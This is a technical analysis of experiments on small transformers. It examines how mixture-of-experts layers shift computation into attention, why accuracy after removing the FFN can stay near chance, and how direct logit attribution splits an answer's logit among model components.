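Three features of the MoE might shift computation into attention: it has less capacity per token, it divides the tokens among experts, and its router learns. Smithline and Mascioli trained additional models to separate their effects.

| Model | Hidden units active for one token | Experts | Router | No-FFN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | – | – | 11.9 ± 3.6% |
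| Narrow dense | 64 | – | – | 23.7 ± 5.3% |
| MoE | 64 | 4, one active | learned | 44.3 ± 12.5% |
| MoE, random routing | 64 | 4, one active | frozen | 49.1 ± 9.5% |
| MoE, two active experts | 128 | 4, two active | learned | 18.7% |

The narrow dense model has an FFN the size of a single expert, and every token uses all of it, so the model has the MoE's reduced capacity per token but no partitioning. The MoE with random routing keeps the four experts, but its router's weights stay at their random starting values while everything else trains.

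From these models, Smithline and Mascioli divide the gap between the dense model and the MoE into two parts:

```
less capacity per token:   23.7 − 11.9 = 11.8 points
partitioning:              44.3 − 23.7 = 20.6 points
total:                     44.3 − 11.9 = 32.4 points
```

They attribute about 12 points to reduced capacity, about 21 to partitioning, and nothing detectable to learned routing. The first two figures must add up to the total because the narrow model's score cancels out, so the correct sum is not evidence that the two causes act independently.

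They repeated the random-routing test on a MoE-GLU, which scored 32.5 ± 6.0% with a learned router and 36.0 ± 7.2% with a frozen one. These models have 64 hidden units per expert and about 1.5 times as many FFN parameters as the dense model. The 41.7% in the first table comes from a narrower MoE-GLU with 42 units per expert and the same number of parameters as the dense model.

### How precise the estimates are with five seeds

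The MoE's no-FFN accuracy varies a lot across seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Such variation is common among networks that perform equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that solved the same task with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the relevant information contained two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in one.

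Testing on more numbers would not help, because the test already covers every possible input. Only more training runs can narrow the uncertainty. Applying Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, to the published averages and standard deviations gives these approximate 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison of no-FFN accuracy | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
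| MoE minus dense | 32.4 | 15 to 50 |
| Narrow dense minus dense | 11.8 | 4 to 19 |
| MoE minus narrow dense | 20.6 | 4 to 38 |
| Random-routing MoE minus narrow dense | 25.4 | 12 to 39 |
| Random-routing MoE minus MoE | 4.8 | −14 to 23 |

(The calculation assumes standard deviations with a divisor of five, not four, because this reproduces the p-values that Smithline and Mascioli report.)

The main effect and the effect of reduced capacity are both clearly real. The split into one third and two thirds is much less certain, because partitioning could account for anywhere from 4 to 38 points.

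Smithline and Mascioli report p ≈ 0.56 for the comparison between random and learned routing and call the two statistically indistinguishable. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain why such a result does not show that two things are equal. A high p-value can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the measurements are too few or too variable to detect one. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms was not significant with five seeds but was with ten.

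An equivalence test is the usual way to show that two things are practically equal. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. For random and learned routing on add-7, that interval runs from about −10 to 20 points. The data would therefore support equivalence only if differences of up to 20 points did not matter, but that is about the size of the whole effect attributed to partitioning.

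Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give an example in which two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. An 80% chance would have taken twelve runs, even if the methods were identical. Given the spreads on add-7, a standard power calculation gives about 27 runs of each model for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 points, again assuming no real difference.

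A different comparison better supports the claim that learned routing is unnecessary. The MoE with random routing scored 25.4 points higher than the narrow dense model, and the interval for this difference is well above zero. Frozen routers are therefore enough to produce a large shift, though learned routing might make it somewhat larger or smaller.

### Why a frozen router can be enough

Learned routers sometimes separate tokens by the operation they require. In the MoE-GLU with the clearest pattern, one expert received 88% of the tokens that required adding 7, and another received 87% of those that required adding 1. In the MoE, removing the expert that handled most of the add-7 tokens lowered accuracy on adding 7 by an average of 31 points, but accuracy on adding 1 by only 7 points. However, specialisation varied widely between seeds, and routers frozen during training produced just as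 much redistribution.

The rest of the model can adapt to a frozen router. On add-7, the router has only 256 weights, while the experts have 33,280 parameters. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, studied a related case in a 31-million-parameter language model, where small gates controlled how much each token could attend to each position. Learning the gates made a large difference only when the rest of the model could not adapt to them. When the rest of the model was trained too, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 48.7 with learned gates and 49.8 with frozen random gates. When only the gates could change, perplexity reached 37.3 with learned gates and stayed at 46.9 with random ones.

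The random-routing control on add-7 is limited as evidence because the model can still influence which expert a token reaches. The frozen router applies a fixed matrix to the vector at each position, but the embeddings and attention that produce this vector continue to change during training, so the routing is not random. The position vectors alone might lead the router to send every ones digit to the same expert. Since the ones place always requires adding 7, that expert would then specialise in adding 7.

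The control shows that the router does not need to be trained, but it leaves open whether the partition must fit the task. An experimenter could test this by assigning each training example to an expert at random, or by measuring how closely the frozen routers' choices match the three operations.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* that frozen routing also works fairly well in language models. In their models of about 80 million parameters, a frozen random router reached a perplexity of 35.0, compared with 33.9 for the best learned router of the same general type. This result comes from a single run and measures only how well the models predict text. Ternovtsii and Bilak did not test whether computation had moved from the experts to attention.

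### Capacity and partitioning interact

If partitioning added 21 points regardless of capacity, a partitioned model with more capacity per token should keep those 21 points. Smithline and Mascioli trained two kinds of model that can test this prediction.

One is the MoE with two active experts out of the same four, so each token passes through 128 hidden units. Even if this removed the whole effect of reduced capacity, partitioning should leave the model at 11.9 + 20.6 = 32.5% without its FFN. The measured figure was 18.7%, so about four fifths of the original gap had disappeared. The MoE-GLU with 64 units in each expert showed a similar drop, from 32.5% to 12.8%.

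Smithline and Mascioli take this result as confirmation of their decomposition. It confirms that the narrow path for each token matters, but it conflicts with a fixed contribution of 21 points from partitioning. One could object that a second active expert also weakens the partitioning, because each expert then processes about half of the tokens instead of a quarter, and two tokens with different pairs of experts often share one expert.

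The other test avoids this problem by using a MoE-GLU in which each expert is as wide as the whole GLU (170 hidden units) and one expert is active per token. Each token gets the same capacity as in the GLU, while the partitioning is as strict as in the standard MoE-GLU. Without its FFN, this model scored 18.3 ± 5.6%, compared with 41.7% for the version with narrow experts.

Arranging the results by width and partitioning makes the pattern easier to see:

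| FFN type and width per token | No partitioning | Four experts, one active |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 256 units | 11.9% | not trained |
| Ordinary, 64 units | 23.7% | 44.3% |
| Gated, 170 units | 9.7% | 18.3% |
| Gated, 42 units | not trained | 41.7% |

The ordinary and gated designs start and end at similar values, with total gaps of 32.4 and 32.0 points, but their controls use different intermediate steps. For the ordinary FFN, the controls first reduce the width (11.8 points) and then add partitioning (20.6 points). For the gated FFN, they first add partitioning (8.6 points) and then reduce the width (23.4 points). Partitioning accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in the ordinary FFN and about a quarter in the gated FFN.

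Quartering the width and partitioning each appear to have a larger effect when applied second, as expected if each makes the other more effective. Quartering the width raised no-FFN accuracy by 23.4 points with partitioning and by 11.8 points without it. The difference is 11.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 21. Smithline and Mascioli also conclude from the MoE-GLU results that width and partitioning interact, although their main breakdown treats the two contributions as separate amounts.

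The evidence for the interaction is good but incomplete, because the comparison combines two types of FFN. Completing the grid would require training two more models, an ordinary MoE with 256 units in each expert and a GLU with 42 units and no experts. Until then, it is safer to attribute the gap of about 32 points to the two changes together than to assign each a fixed share.

It is also unclear why they reinforce each other. Smithline and Mascioli conjecture that when training limits how much of the FFN each token can use, gradient descent moves the work that attention can do into attention. One plausible reason is that every token helps train attention, while each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. A narrow expert might then learn more slowly than attention, while a wide one might keep up. Measuring no-FFN accuracy at intervals during training would help test this by showing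 whether attention takes on the work early or only after the experts have begun to learn it.

### Equal parameters or equal computation

The size of the effect also depends on what "the same size" means when comparing designs. The three versions of the MoE-GLU with one active expert differ only in the width of their experts:

| Hidden units in each expert | FFN parameters relative to dense | No-FFN accuracy |
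|---|---|---|
| 42 | about 1 times | 41.7 ± 2.8% |
| 64 | about 1.5 times | 32.5 ± 6.0% |
| 170 | about 4 times | 18.3 ± 5.6% |

The narrowest version has the same total parameters as the dense model, and the widest has about the same computation per token. Matching computation instead of parameters shrinks the gap to the dense model from 29.8 points to 6.4, which is not clearly different from zero with five seeds. The GLU is a fairer comparison for a model with gated experts, and the gap to it is 8.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 16. Some redistribution therefore probably remains at equal computation, but much less than the headline figure.

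Comparing models with equal parameters suits the question of whether a shortage of capacity per token can move computation into attention. But an engineer who replaces a dense FFN with a mixture of experts usually wants to add parameters while keeping computation per token about constant. The small gap at equal computation is more relevant to that engineer, though Smithline and Mascioli measured it only for the MoE-GLU and not for the ordinary MoE.

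The same choice can even reverse which design looks better. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiments, a dense language model with as many parameters as the MoE reached a perplexity of 29.4, better than the MoE's 33.9. A dense model with the same active computation reached 34.5, slightly worse than the MoE. A claim that experts shift work into attention therefore needs to state which quantity was held equal between the models and how many hidden units each token could use.

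## Why accuracy after ablation can stay near chance while the strategy changes

On add-7, replacing the dense FFN with a mixture of experts raised no-FFN accuracy by 32 percentage points. On the other two tasks, Smithline and Mascioli found low no-FFN accuracy in all four designs:

| Design | Modular addition, no FFN | Histogram counting, no FFN |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| GLU | 1.4% | 9.8% |
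| MoE | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| MoE-GLU | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Random guessing | 0.9% | 10% |

Two models can both score near chance without their FFNs even when attention does very different amounts of the computation in each. These scores therefore don't establish that all four designs solve each task in the same way, with the FFN doing almost all the computation, though that may be true for some of them.

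### Three causes of a near-chance score

One possible cause is that attention cannot complete the computation alone, however much of it moves there from the FFN.

Attention may also compute much of the answer but leave it in a form that the unembedding cannot use. In the intact model, the FFN converts it into a usable form. Ablating the FFN leaves the information in the residual stream, but the logits no longer reflect it.

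Accuracy can also be too coarse to show a change. In modular addition, the correct answer could rise from last to second among the 113 logits without increasing accuracy.

The easiest way to investigate is to rescore the same ablated runs by log-probability or by the rank of the correct answer. Either measure can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy, as log-probability did in Huang's tests on GPT-2 small.

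An experimenter can look for unreadable information by freezing the trained embedding and attention and training a new linear output layer on their output. If the new layer gives the right answers, the information was there, but the model's own unembedding could not use it.

If the new layer fails, the next step is to train models that never had an FFN. If these models learn the task, attention can do it alone, and the original model just split the computation differently between attention and the FFN. If they fail, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a poor learning rate, too little training, or a limit on what attention can compute.

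### A count that only the feed-forward network can translate

A model can hold the right answer and still score at chance. For example, suppose a model has to count how often a symbol occurs, and the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. The vector at each position has five coordinates. Attention puts its estimate of the count, y, in the first. The unembedding ignores that coordinate and reads the other four, one for each possible answer.

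The FFN connects the two. It reads y and adds this score to the coordinate for each answer c:

```
s_c(y) = c·y − c²/2
```

For y = 3, the four scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so the model answers 3. The scores for two neighbouring answers are equal when y is halfway between them, so the FFN rounds y to the nearest whole number. Behrens and colleagues turn a count into class scores in the same way, using straight lines with increasing slopes.

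Now compare a model whose attention counts exactly with one whose attention is noisy:

| Attention | y for counts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Intact accuracy | No-FFN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 100% | 25% |
| Noisy | 1.4, 1.7, 3.3, 3.6 | 100% | 25% |

Without the FFN, the four answer coordinates are all zero in both models, so each model can only guess. No-FFN accuracy would still be 25% if the noise grew until the intact model made mistakes, or if attention only passed on the symbols and left all the counting to the FFN.

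Letting the unembedding read y directly would not necessarily raise accuracy after ablation. Suppose it gave each answer c the score c·y. The constants −c²/2 would still come from the FFN. Without them, the ablated model would always choose 4, the answer with the largest slope, and would again be right 25% of the time.

Training allows this arrangement because it only adjusts the whole model to give correct answers. As long as the FFN translates the count, training does not push attention to put it where the unembedding could read it directly.

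### Modular addition and the limits of attention

Modular addition is the clearest case of a task that attention cannot fully do alone. If the attention weights at the equals sign are the same for every question, attention's output there is the sum of one vector that depends on the first number, a, and another that depends on the second number, b. The unembedding is linear, so without the FFN the logit for each answer c splits in the same way:

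```
logit_c(a, b) = f_c(a) + g_c(b)
```

No model of this form can answer every question correctly. If one could, the logit for the correct answer, a + b, would always be higher than the logit for the next number, a + b + 1 (both sums wrap around at 113). The total logit over all 12,769 questions would then also be higher for the correct answers.

But for any fixed a, the correct answer takes each of the 113 values once as b varies, and so does the number after it. So each total contains every f_c(a) exactly once and, by the same reasoning, every g_c(b) once. The totals are therefore equal, which contradicts the assumption.

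In the trained models, the attention weights depend on the two numbers. This gives attention a limited way to combine them nonlinearly, so the argument does not strictly apply.

The limits of attention can explain why no design gets close to 100% accuracy without FFNs, but they do not imply that accuracy must be near chance. A model could use the scores c·(a + b) − c²/2 from the counting example, which fit the required form. It would then be right whenever a + b is below 113, which is true for 6441 questions, or 50.4%. The trained models reach at most 7.5% without their FFNs, and the limits of attention do not explain why their accuracy is that low.

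The average for the dense design includes models that had not learned the task. Their mean intact accuracy was only 66.8%, compared with 99.6% for the MoEs. Three of the five dense models had learned the task by the end of training, so the other two averaged about 17%. When an intact model cannot do a task, its no-FFN accuracy is little evidence of how the computation is divided between attention and the FFN.

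Without their FFNs, the three successful models averaged at most about 1.7% accuracy, given that all five models had a mean of 1.34% and a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The low overall mean is therefore not due to the two failures pulling down a much higher average. The MoEs averaged 7.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so their advantage is real. Welch's method gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points for the difference.

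The MoE's attention therefore seems to contribute more to modular addition than the dense model's does, as on add-7. Describing both scores as "near chance" would hide this difference.

### Two ways to count

In histogram counting, accuracy after ablation can stay near chance while the strategy changes, at least partly because the unembedding cannot decode what attention has computed. Behrens and colleagues describe two strategies for this task that divide the computation differently between attention and feed-forward layers. In the sequence 7, 3, 7, 7, 12, 3, 30, 5, 5, 7, for example, the correct output for the first 7 is 4, because 7 appears four times.

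In relation-based counting, attention compares the 7 with every token in the sequence and gives more weight to those that match. Suppose each matching token gets weight 2, every other token gets weight 1, and all embeddings have a component of size 1 along one shared direction. With four 7s among the ten tokens, attention's output along that direction is 4 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 14. For a symbol that occurs three times, it would be 3 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 13, so each additional match adds 1. The FFN only has to turn this number into class scores, which it can do with a single hidden unit.

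In inventory-based counting, attention can average the ten embeddings without comparing tokens, so its output contains four tenths of the embedding for 7, two tenths of the embedding for 3, and so on. The FFN has one hidden unit for each of the 32 symbols in the alphabet. Each unit measures how much of its symbol's embedding is in the vector and subtracts 1.

The residual stream also contains the full embedding of the token at the current position, so the unit for 7 gets 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, while the unit for 3 gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The activation function sets negative values to zero, so only the unit for 7 stays active, and its value is the count divided by ten. This works neatly when the embeddings of different symbols are at right angles.

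The softmax in ordinary attention removes the signal that relation-based counting needs, because it makes the weights sum to one. For the symbol that occurs four times, the weights 2 and 1 become 2/14 and 1/14, and the total along the shared direction is 14/14 = 1. For the symbol that occurs three times, the total is 13/13 = 1. Every count gives the same total, so the shared direction no longer carries any information about the count.

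Adding a special token at the start of every sequence can solve this problem. In one construction by Behrens and colleagues, the special token gets the same weight as a match, so its share of the total falls as the number of matches rises. With ten ordinary tokens, its share is 18.8% for a count of 1, 13.9% for a count of 4 and 9.6% for a count of 9. The special token adds its own direction to attention's output, and the FFN can read the count from the strength of that direction.

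Without a special token, some information about the count remains, because the total share of attention on the 7s still grows with the number of 7s. But this information lies in a different direction for each symbol, so the FFN needs a separate hidden unit for each one. Consistent with this analysis, models with a softmax and no special token came close to 100% accuracy only when the vector length and the number of hidden units were both larger than the alphabet.

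Smithline and Mascioli classify the GLU and the MoE-GLU as inventory-based and the dense model and the MoE as relation-based, although all four designs give each token at least 85 hidden units, enough for an inventory of 32 symbols. The relation-based results are surprising for models with a softmax and no special token, but the argument about the softmax concerns a single attention head without position vectors, and these models have four heads and learned position vectors.

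The labels are also less clear-cut than they sound. Behrens and colleagues could not determine whether models with the capacity for both strategies had learned one or a mixture.

The classification is based on linear probes, which recover the correct count from the vectors after attention 76% of the time in the dense model and 90% in the MoE. Much of the count is therefore available before the FFN runs, and more of it in the MoE than in the dense model. Yet without their FFNs, both models get only about 12% right, and their accuracies differ by only half a percentage point.

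### Which counts survive the ablation

The accuracy for each count gives a more detailed picture of what the models can do without their FFNs:

| Correct count | Dense | GLU | MoE | MoE-GLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 30% | 7% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | 62% | 27% | 57% |
| 5 | 38% | 7% | 64% | 3% |
| 6 | 14% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
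| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum | 117% | 101% | 124% | 101% |

After ablation, the models still give right answers only for counts in the middle of the range, around 4 and 5 in the dense model and the MoE and around 3 and 4 in the two gated designs. According to Smithline and Mascioli, this is consistent with attention keeping the approximate count while the softmax removes its exact size.

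But a model could produce the same pattern with no information about the count. If it answered 4 about 60% of the time and 3 about 30% of the time, whatever the sequence, it would be right on about 60% of the sequences with a count of 4, 30% of those with a count of 3, and very few of the rest.

The sums in the last row help to separate these explanations. If a model's answers do not depend on the correct count, its accuracy on examples where the correct count is 4 equals the share of all its answers that are 4. The same holds for every other count, so these accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%.

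The two gated designs reach 101%, which is 100% within rounding, so their ablated answers carry almost no information about the count. The dense model reaches 117% and the MoE 124%, more than rounding can explain, so their ablated answers still depend somewhat on the correct count. The difference between 117% and 124% may be due to chance, since Smithline and Mascioli do not report how much the individual entries vary between seeds.

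Overall accuracy is too coarse a score to show the contrast between gated and ungated designs, because all four averages are between 9.8% and 12.0%. The problem of unreadable information also occurs here.

The usual 10% baseline is also too low. Without attention, the four designs score between 17.0% and 19.4%. In that case, the model has access to only one token, which carries no information about how often it occurs, so the best it can do is always give the most common count. That count must therefore make up at least about 19% of the correct answers. Without their FFNs, all four designs score lower than a model that always gives this count. Missing information alone cannot explain this, so the ablation must also push the answers towards wrong counts, much as removing the constants did in the numerical example.

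### Freezing a component instead of removing it

Testing whether attention could have learned to manage without the FFN requires new training runs. There are two ways to do this, and both are easy to confuse with ablation:

| Experiment | What the experimenter does | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Component ablation | Trains the whole model, then zeroes the FFN | The trained model can work without its FFN |
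| Frozen-component training | Leaves the FFN at its random starting weights and trains everything else | The other parts can learn the task with the help of a random FFN |
| Attention-only training | Builds and trains the model without an FFN | The other parts can learn the task unaided |

Smithline and Mascioli's results with frozen components were more varied on modular addition and histogram counting than on add-7, which every design learned perfectly:

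| Design | Modular addition, frozen attention | Modular addition, frozen FFN | Histogram, frozen attention | Histogram, frozen FFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 3.9 ± 3.8% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| GLU | 100% | 58.5 ± 46.4% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| MoE | 99.8% | 1.6 ± 1.2% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| MoE-GLU | 83.5 ± 23.4% | 40.5 ± 44.7% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

In histogram counting, all designs reached between 94% and 99% accuracy with either component frozen. But when both components train together, removing the FFN lowers accuracy to between 10% and 12%. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that the components play complementary roles in the jointly trained model, and that a model's ability to learn a task with one component frozen does not make the components substitutable.

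That conclusion is sound, but they go too far when they also describe histogram counting as solvable by either component "alone", because a frozen component still runs. Random attention still mixes the tokens, and if it gives them roughly equal weights, it already does everything inventory-based counting requires of attention.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the random attention and FFN weights in two-layer transformers and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. With 1024-dimensional vectors, these models scored 100% on modular addition with numbers below 199. Training places the inputs in a small subspace where the random network already computes something close to the required function.

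The vectors have to be long enough for this to work. With vectors of length 16, the frozen models scored 1.3%, while fully trained models of the same size reached 97.2%. The input embeddings also have to be trained. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding of the larger models, accuracy was 47.9% on the training questions but 0.4% on new ones, which is no better than guessing.

Failure with a frozen component is not conclusive either. Smithline and Mascioli's dense models with frozen FFNs scored only 3.9% on modular addition, even though their attention was trainable. The models had one layer and vectors of length 128, so they may have had too few random features, or training may not have found a way to use them.

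The results for the gated designs also suggest that the random features matter. A mean of 58.5% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points implies that some GLU models nearly solved modular addition while others learned almost nothing. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that the random GLU sometimes provides a basis that attention can use. This is plausible because a GLU can multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and the additive logits lack such products.

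The opposite arrangement, in which attention is restricted, is more reliable. Dong and colleagues trained models on modular addition with numbers up to 599 and restricted attention in two ways. One version kept the query and key weights random but trained the value weights. The other used a fixed random matrix to mix the tokens regardless of their content. Both versions reached 100% accuracy, so the FFN can do the nonlinear part of modular addition as long as something mixes the two numbers.

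On other tasks, accuracy can depend heavily on which part of attention the experimenter freezes. When models had to look up a value in a list, those with random queries and keys still reached 97%, because the scores between tokens still depended on the input. Those with the fixed matrix reached only 11%. Describing a model as working "with frozen attention" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether its attention scores can still depend on the input.

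### Training without feed-forward layers

Attention-only training avoids the ambiguity of random features, because the model has no FFN to supply them. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained their main attention-only language model, which had 20 layers and 24 million parameters, on 105 billion tokens of text. They compared it with three standard transformers because removing the FFNs changes the parameter count, the amount of computation and the possible depth all at once.

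| Quantity held equal | Layers in the standard model | Parameters in the standard model | Lead of the standard model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24 million | about 0.006 |

The standard model's lead is the difference between the two models' average log-probability of the correct next token. A lead of 0.470 nats means that the attention-only model typically gives the correct token about 63% of the probability that the standard model does. When the models have the same number of parameters, the figure is more than 99%.

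The last comparison used three pairs of models. In two of them the gap was almost identical, at 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In the third, the attention-only model did better after the standard model became unstable near the end of training.

Attention can learn to do most of what FFNs normally do in small language models if the parameters freed by removing the FFNs go into additional attention layers. The extra depth is probably essential because, without FFNs, the nonlinear computation has to come mainly from how the attention weights depend on the tokens. A model with twenty layers can do this far more times than Smithline and Mascioli's single-layer models.

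After 105 billion tokens, the remaining gap was concentrated in the opening questions of the training documents, where there is little earlier text to draw on. The attention-only models did better on science questions that came with a supporting passage (74.2% correct, compared with 66.1%), but worse at predicting the last word of a passage from an unfamiliar kind of text (11.1%, compared with 13.4%). This suggests that attention is good at using information in the context, while FFNs help more when the model has to rely on information stored in its weights.

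To test this explanation, Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted that the gap would be between 0.02 and 0.05 nats on educational web pages, which require more stored knowledge. They then trained a pair of models on such pages and measured a gap of 0.040 nats. This is good support, but it comes from a single pair, and no model in the study had more than 87 million parameters.

They also found signs that storage moves to attention when a model has no FFN. In standard models, the second matrix of the FFN came to use more independent directions during the main phase of training. In attention-only models, the same happened to W_O, the matrix through which attention adds its output to the residual stream.

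Zeroing the FFNs in the trained standard models could raise the loss by more than 0.006 nats. Even the equal-depth comparison involved models trained without FFNs from the start, so their attention layers had adapted to having none. In an ablated model, the attention layers were trained to work with FFNs and are not retrained after the FFNs are removed.

The obvious next experiment for histogram counting is to train a model with no FFN, which Smithline and Mascioli do not report doing. If such a model reached high accuracy, attention alone could do the whole task, and the collapse after ablation would come only from how joint training divides the work between attention and the FFN. If it failed repeatedly at different widths and learning rates, at least one step of counting would probably be beyond a single layer of attention.

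## Direct logit attribution: how much each component adds to the answer

Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits an answer's logit in the intact model into the amount each component adds. It can therefore reveal a change in how much attention and the FFN each contribute to the logit, even if every accuracy stays the same. It needs only an ordinary run of the trained model.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

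In a one-layer transformer without normalisation, the final vector at the answer position is the sum of the embedding, attention's output and the FFN's output. The unembedding is linear, so multiplying the sum by W_U gives the same logits as multiplying each part separately and adding the results:

```
logits = W_U (x_embed + x_attn + x_ffn)
       = W_U x_embed  +  W_U x_attn  +  W_U x_ffn
```

Let u_t be the row of W_U for answer t. A component with output x_i contributes u_t · x_i to the logit of t, which is negative if the component lowers that logit.

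Because attention's output is a sum over its heads, its contribution splits further into one term per head. The heads' effects on a probability do not add up in this way, as *TPA* (2025) points out, because the softmax is nonlinear. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so head h contributes this much to the logit of t through position j:

```
c(h, j) = α_hj  u_t · (v_hj W_h)
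```

Here α_hj is the attention weight, v_hj is the value at position j and W_h is the head's block of W_O. On add-7, these terms could show whether a head that favours the right tens digit gets it from the input's tens digit or from the answer's ones digit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up such terms to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

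Computing a component's share of the correct logit takes four steps:

1. Run the intact model and save the embedding, attention's output and the FFN's output at the position that produces the answer.
2. Take the dot product of each with u_t, where t is the correct answer.
3. Check that the results, plus any bias in the output layer, add up to the model's own logit.
4. Divide each component's contribution by the total, and average over inputs and seeds.

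The check in the third step catches most coding errors. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, includes it as an automatic test and requires agreement to floating-point precision.

The embedding also contributes to the logits. On add-7, W_U is the transpose of the embedding table, so the embedding tends to favour repeating the token at that position. In the tens and hundreds places, a repeat is right only 10% of the time, so attention and the FFN have to outweigh this tendency the other 90% of the time.

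### Shares on add-7 and modular addition

Smithline and Mascioli found that on add-7, attention supplies about 60% of the correct logit in the MoE and about 40% in the dense model. On modular addition, the FFN supplies 88% to 99%.

These shares agree with the ablation results, but they aren't independent evidence because both measures depend on the attention term. No-FFN accuracy measures how often the embedding and attention terms together rank the correct answer first, while attention's share measures how large the attention term is for the correct answer alone.

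The two measures differ widely in the dense model. Attention supplies about 40% of the correct logit, but the model gets only 12% of the digits right without the FFN. For most digits, the embedding and attention together must therefore give some wrong answer a logit at least as high as the right one's.

A component can be important even if its share of the correct logit is small. On modular addition, attention supplies at most about 12% of the correct logit, yet without it no design does better than guessing. Attention brings the two numbers together and the FFN combines them. DLA attributes the result to the FFN because it counts only what a component adds directly to the logits, not its effect on later components.

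### One dominant head or four equal ones

The larger contribution from attention in the MoE could come from all four heads or mostly from one. To find out, Smithline and Mascioli calculated the top head's share of the heads' contributions, ignoring their signs:

```
top head's share = |c_1| / (|c_1| + |c_2| + |c_3| + |c_4|)
```

An even split would give 0.25. The calculation leaves out the bias that attention adds after W_O, since it belongs to no particular head.

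| Model (add-7) | Top head's share, tens and hundreds places | No-FFN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.29 | 11.9% |
| Narrow dense | 0.57 | 23.7% |
| MoE, random routing | 0.63 | 49.1% |
| MoE, learned routing | 0.63 | 44.3% |

The difference appears only in these two places. In the overflow place, one head already dominates in the dense model, and the other designs do not raise its share.

Smithline and Mascioli rank the heads within each seed before averaging because a head's number is arbitrary. Exchanging two heads, along with their blocks of W_O, leaves the model's output unchanged, so the random starting weights determine which head learns which function. Suppose one of four heads supplies 70% and the others 10% each in every seed, but a different head dominates in each of four seeds. Averaging by head number gives every head (70 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 25%, which hides the dominant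 head. Averaging by rank gives 70% for the top-ranked head.

Ranking the heads also raises the top share by itself, because the largest of four shares is always at least 0.25. If every way of dividing the total among four heads were equally likely, the largest share would average 0.52. Top shares of 0.57 and 0.63 are therefore unremarkable, while the dense model's 0.29 reflects a surprisingly even split.

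The ranking method may explain part of this. Smithline and Mascioli rank heads by their total contribution. If that total covers all four output places, the top head in the dense model may be the one that dominates the overflow place. That head could supply an average share of the tens digit while another head supplies most of it. Ranking the heads separately for each place would show whether this happens.

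Smithline and Mascioli also argue that head concentration follows the same progression as no-FFN accuracy, from the dense model through the narrow one to the MoE. The order is similar, but the step sizes differ. Narrowing the FFN accounts for about four fifths of the rise in the top head's share (0.28 of 0.34), but only about a third of the rise in no-FFN accuracy. Attention can therefore come to rely on one head without becoming much better at producing answers alone.

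### Why differences are safer than shares

A component can supply most of the correct logit without helping the model choose the correct answer. Suppose attention and the FFN make these contributions, with nothing from the embedding:

| Component | Correct token | Rival token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| FFN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The FFN supplies 60% of the correct answer's logit, but it raises the rival answer's logit by the same amount. Attention supplies the whole margin of 3 between them. Something similar may happen in the tens place of add-7. The FFN supplies about 60% of the correct logit there, but activation patching suggests that attention more often determines the digit.

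A component's share can also change without any change in the model's behaviour. If the FFN added another 10 to every logit, it would supply 16 of the correct token's logit of 20, and its share would rise from 60% to 80%. The probabilities would stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Anything added equally to both logits cancels in their difference. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. To attribute the logit difference to components, an experimenter replaces u_t in the second step with u_correct − u_rival.

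The choice of rival determines what the result means. For 593 + 7 on add-7, the correct tens digit is 0, and without a carry it would be 9, so the difference between the logits for 0 and 9 isolates the carry. When there is no natural rival, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) subtracts the average of all the rows of W_U from u_t. A component's contribution is then how much more it raises the correct answer's logit than the average logit.

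Splitting a logit difference by component can show which components work against each other. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for the difference between two possible labels, in language models that learn a labelling task from examples in the prompt. Attention heads in the last six layers supply the answer, while the last FFNs push the difference towards whichever label appeared most often.

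Percentages are also hard to interpret when contributions have opposite signs, even for a margin. If attention adds 5 to the margin and the FFN subtracts 2, attention supplies 167% of the resulting margin of 3, but 71% of the two contributions' combined absolute size. Reporting the contributions in logits is clearer.

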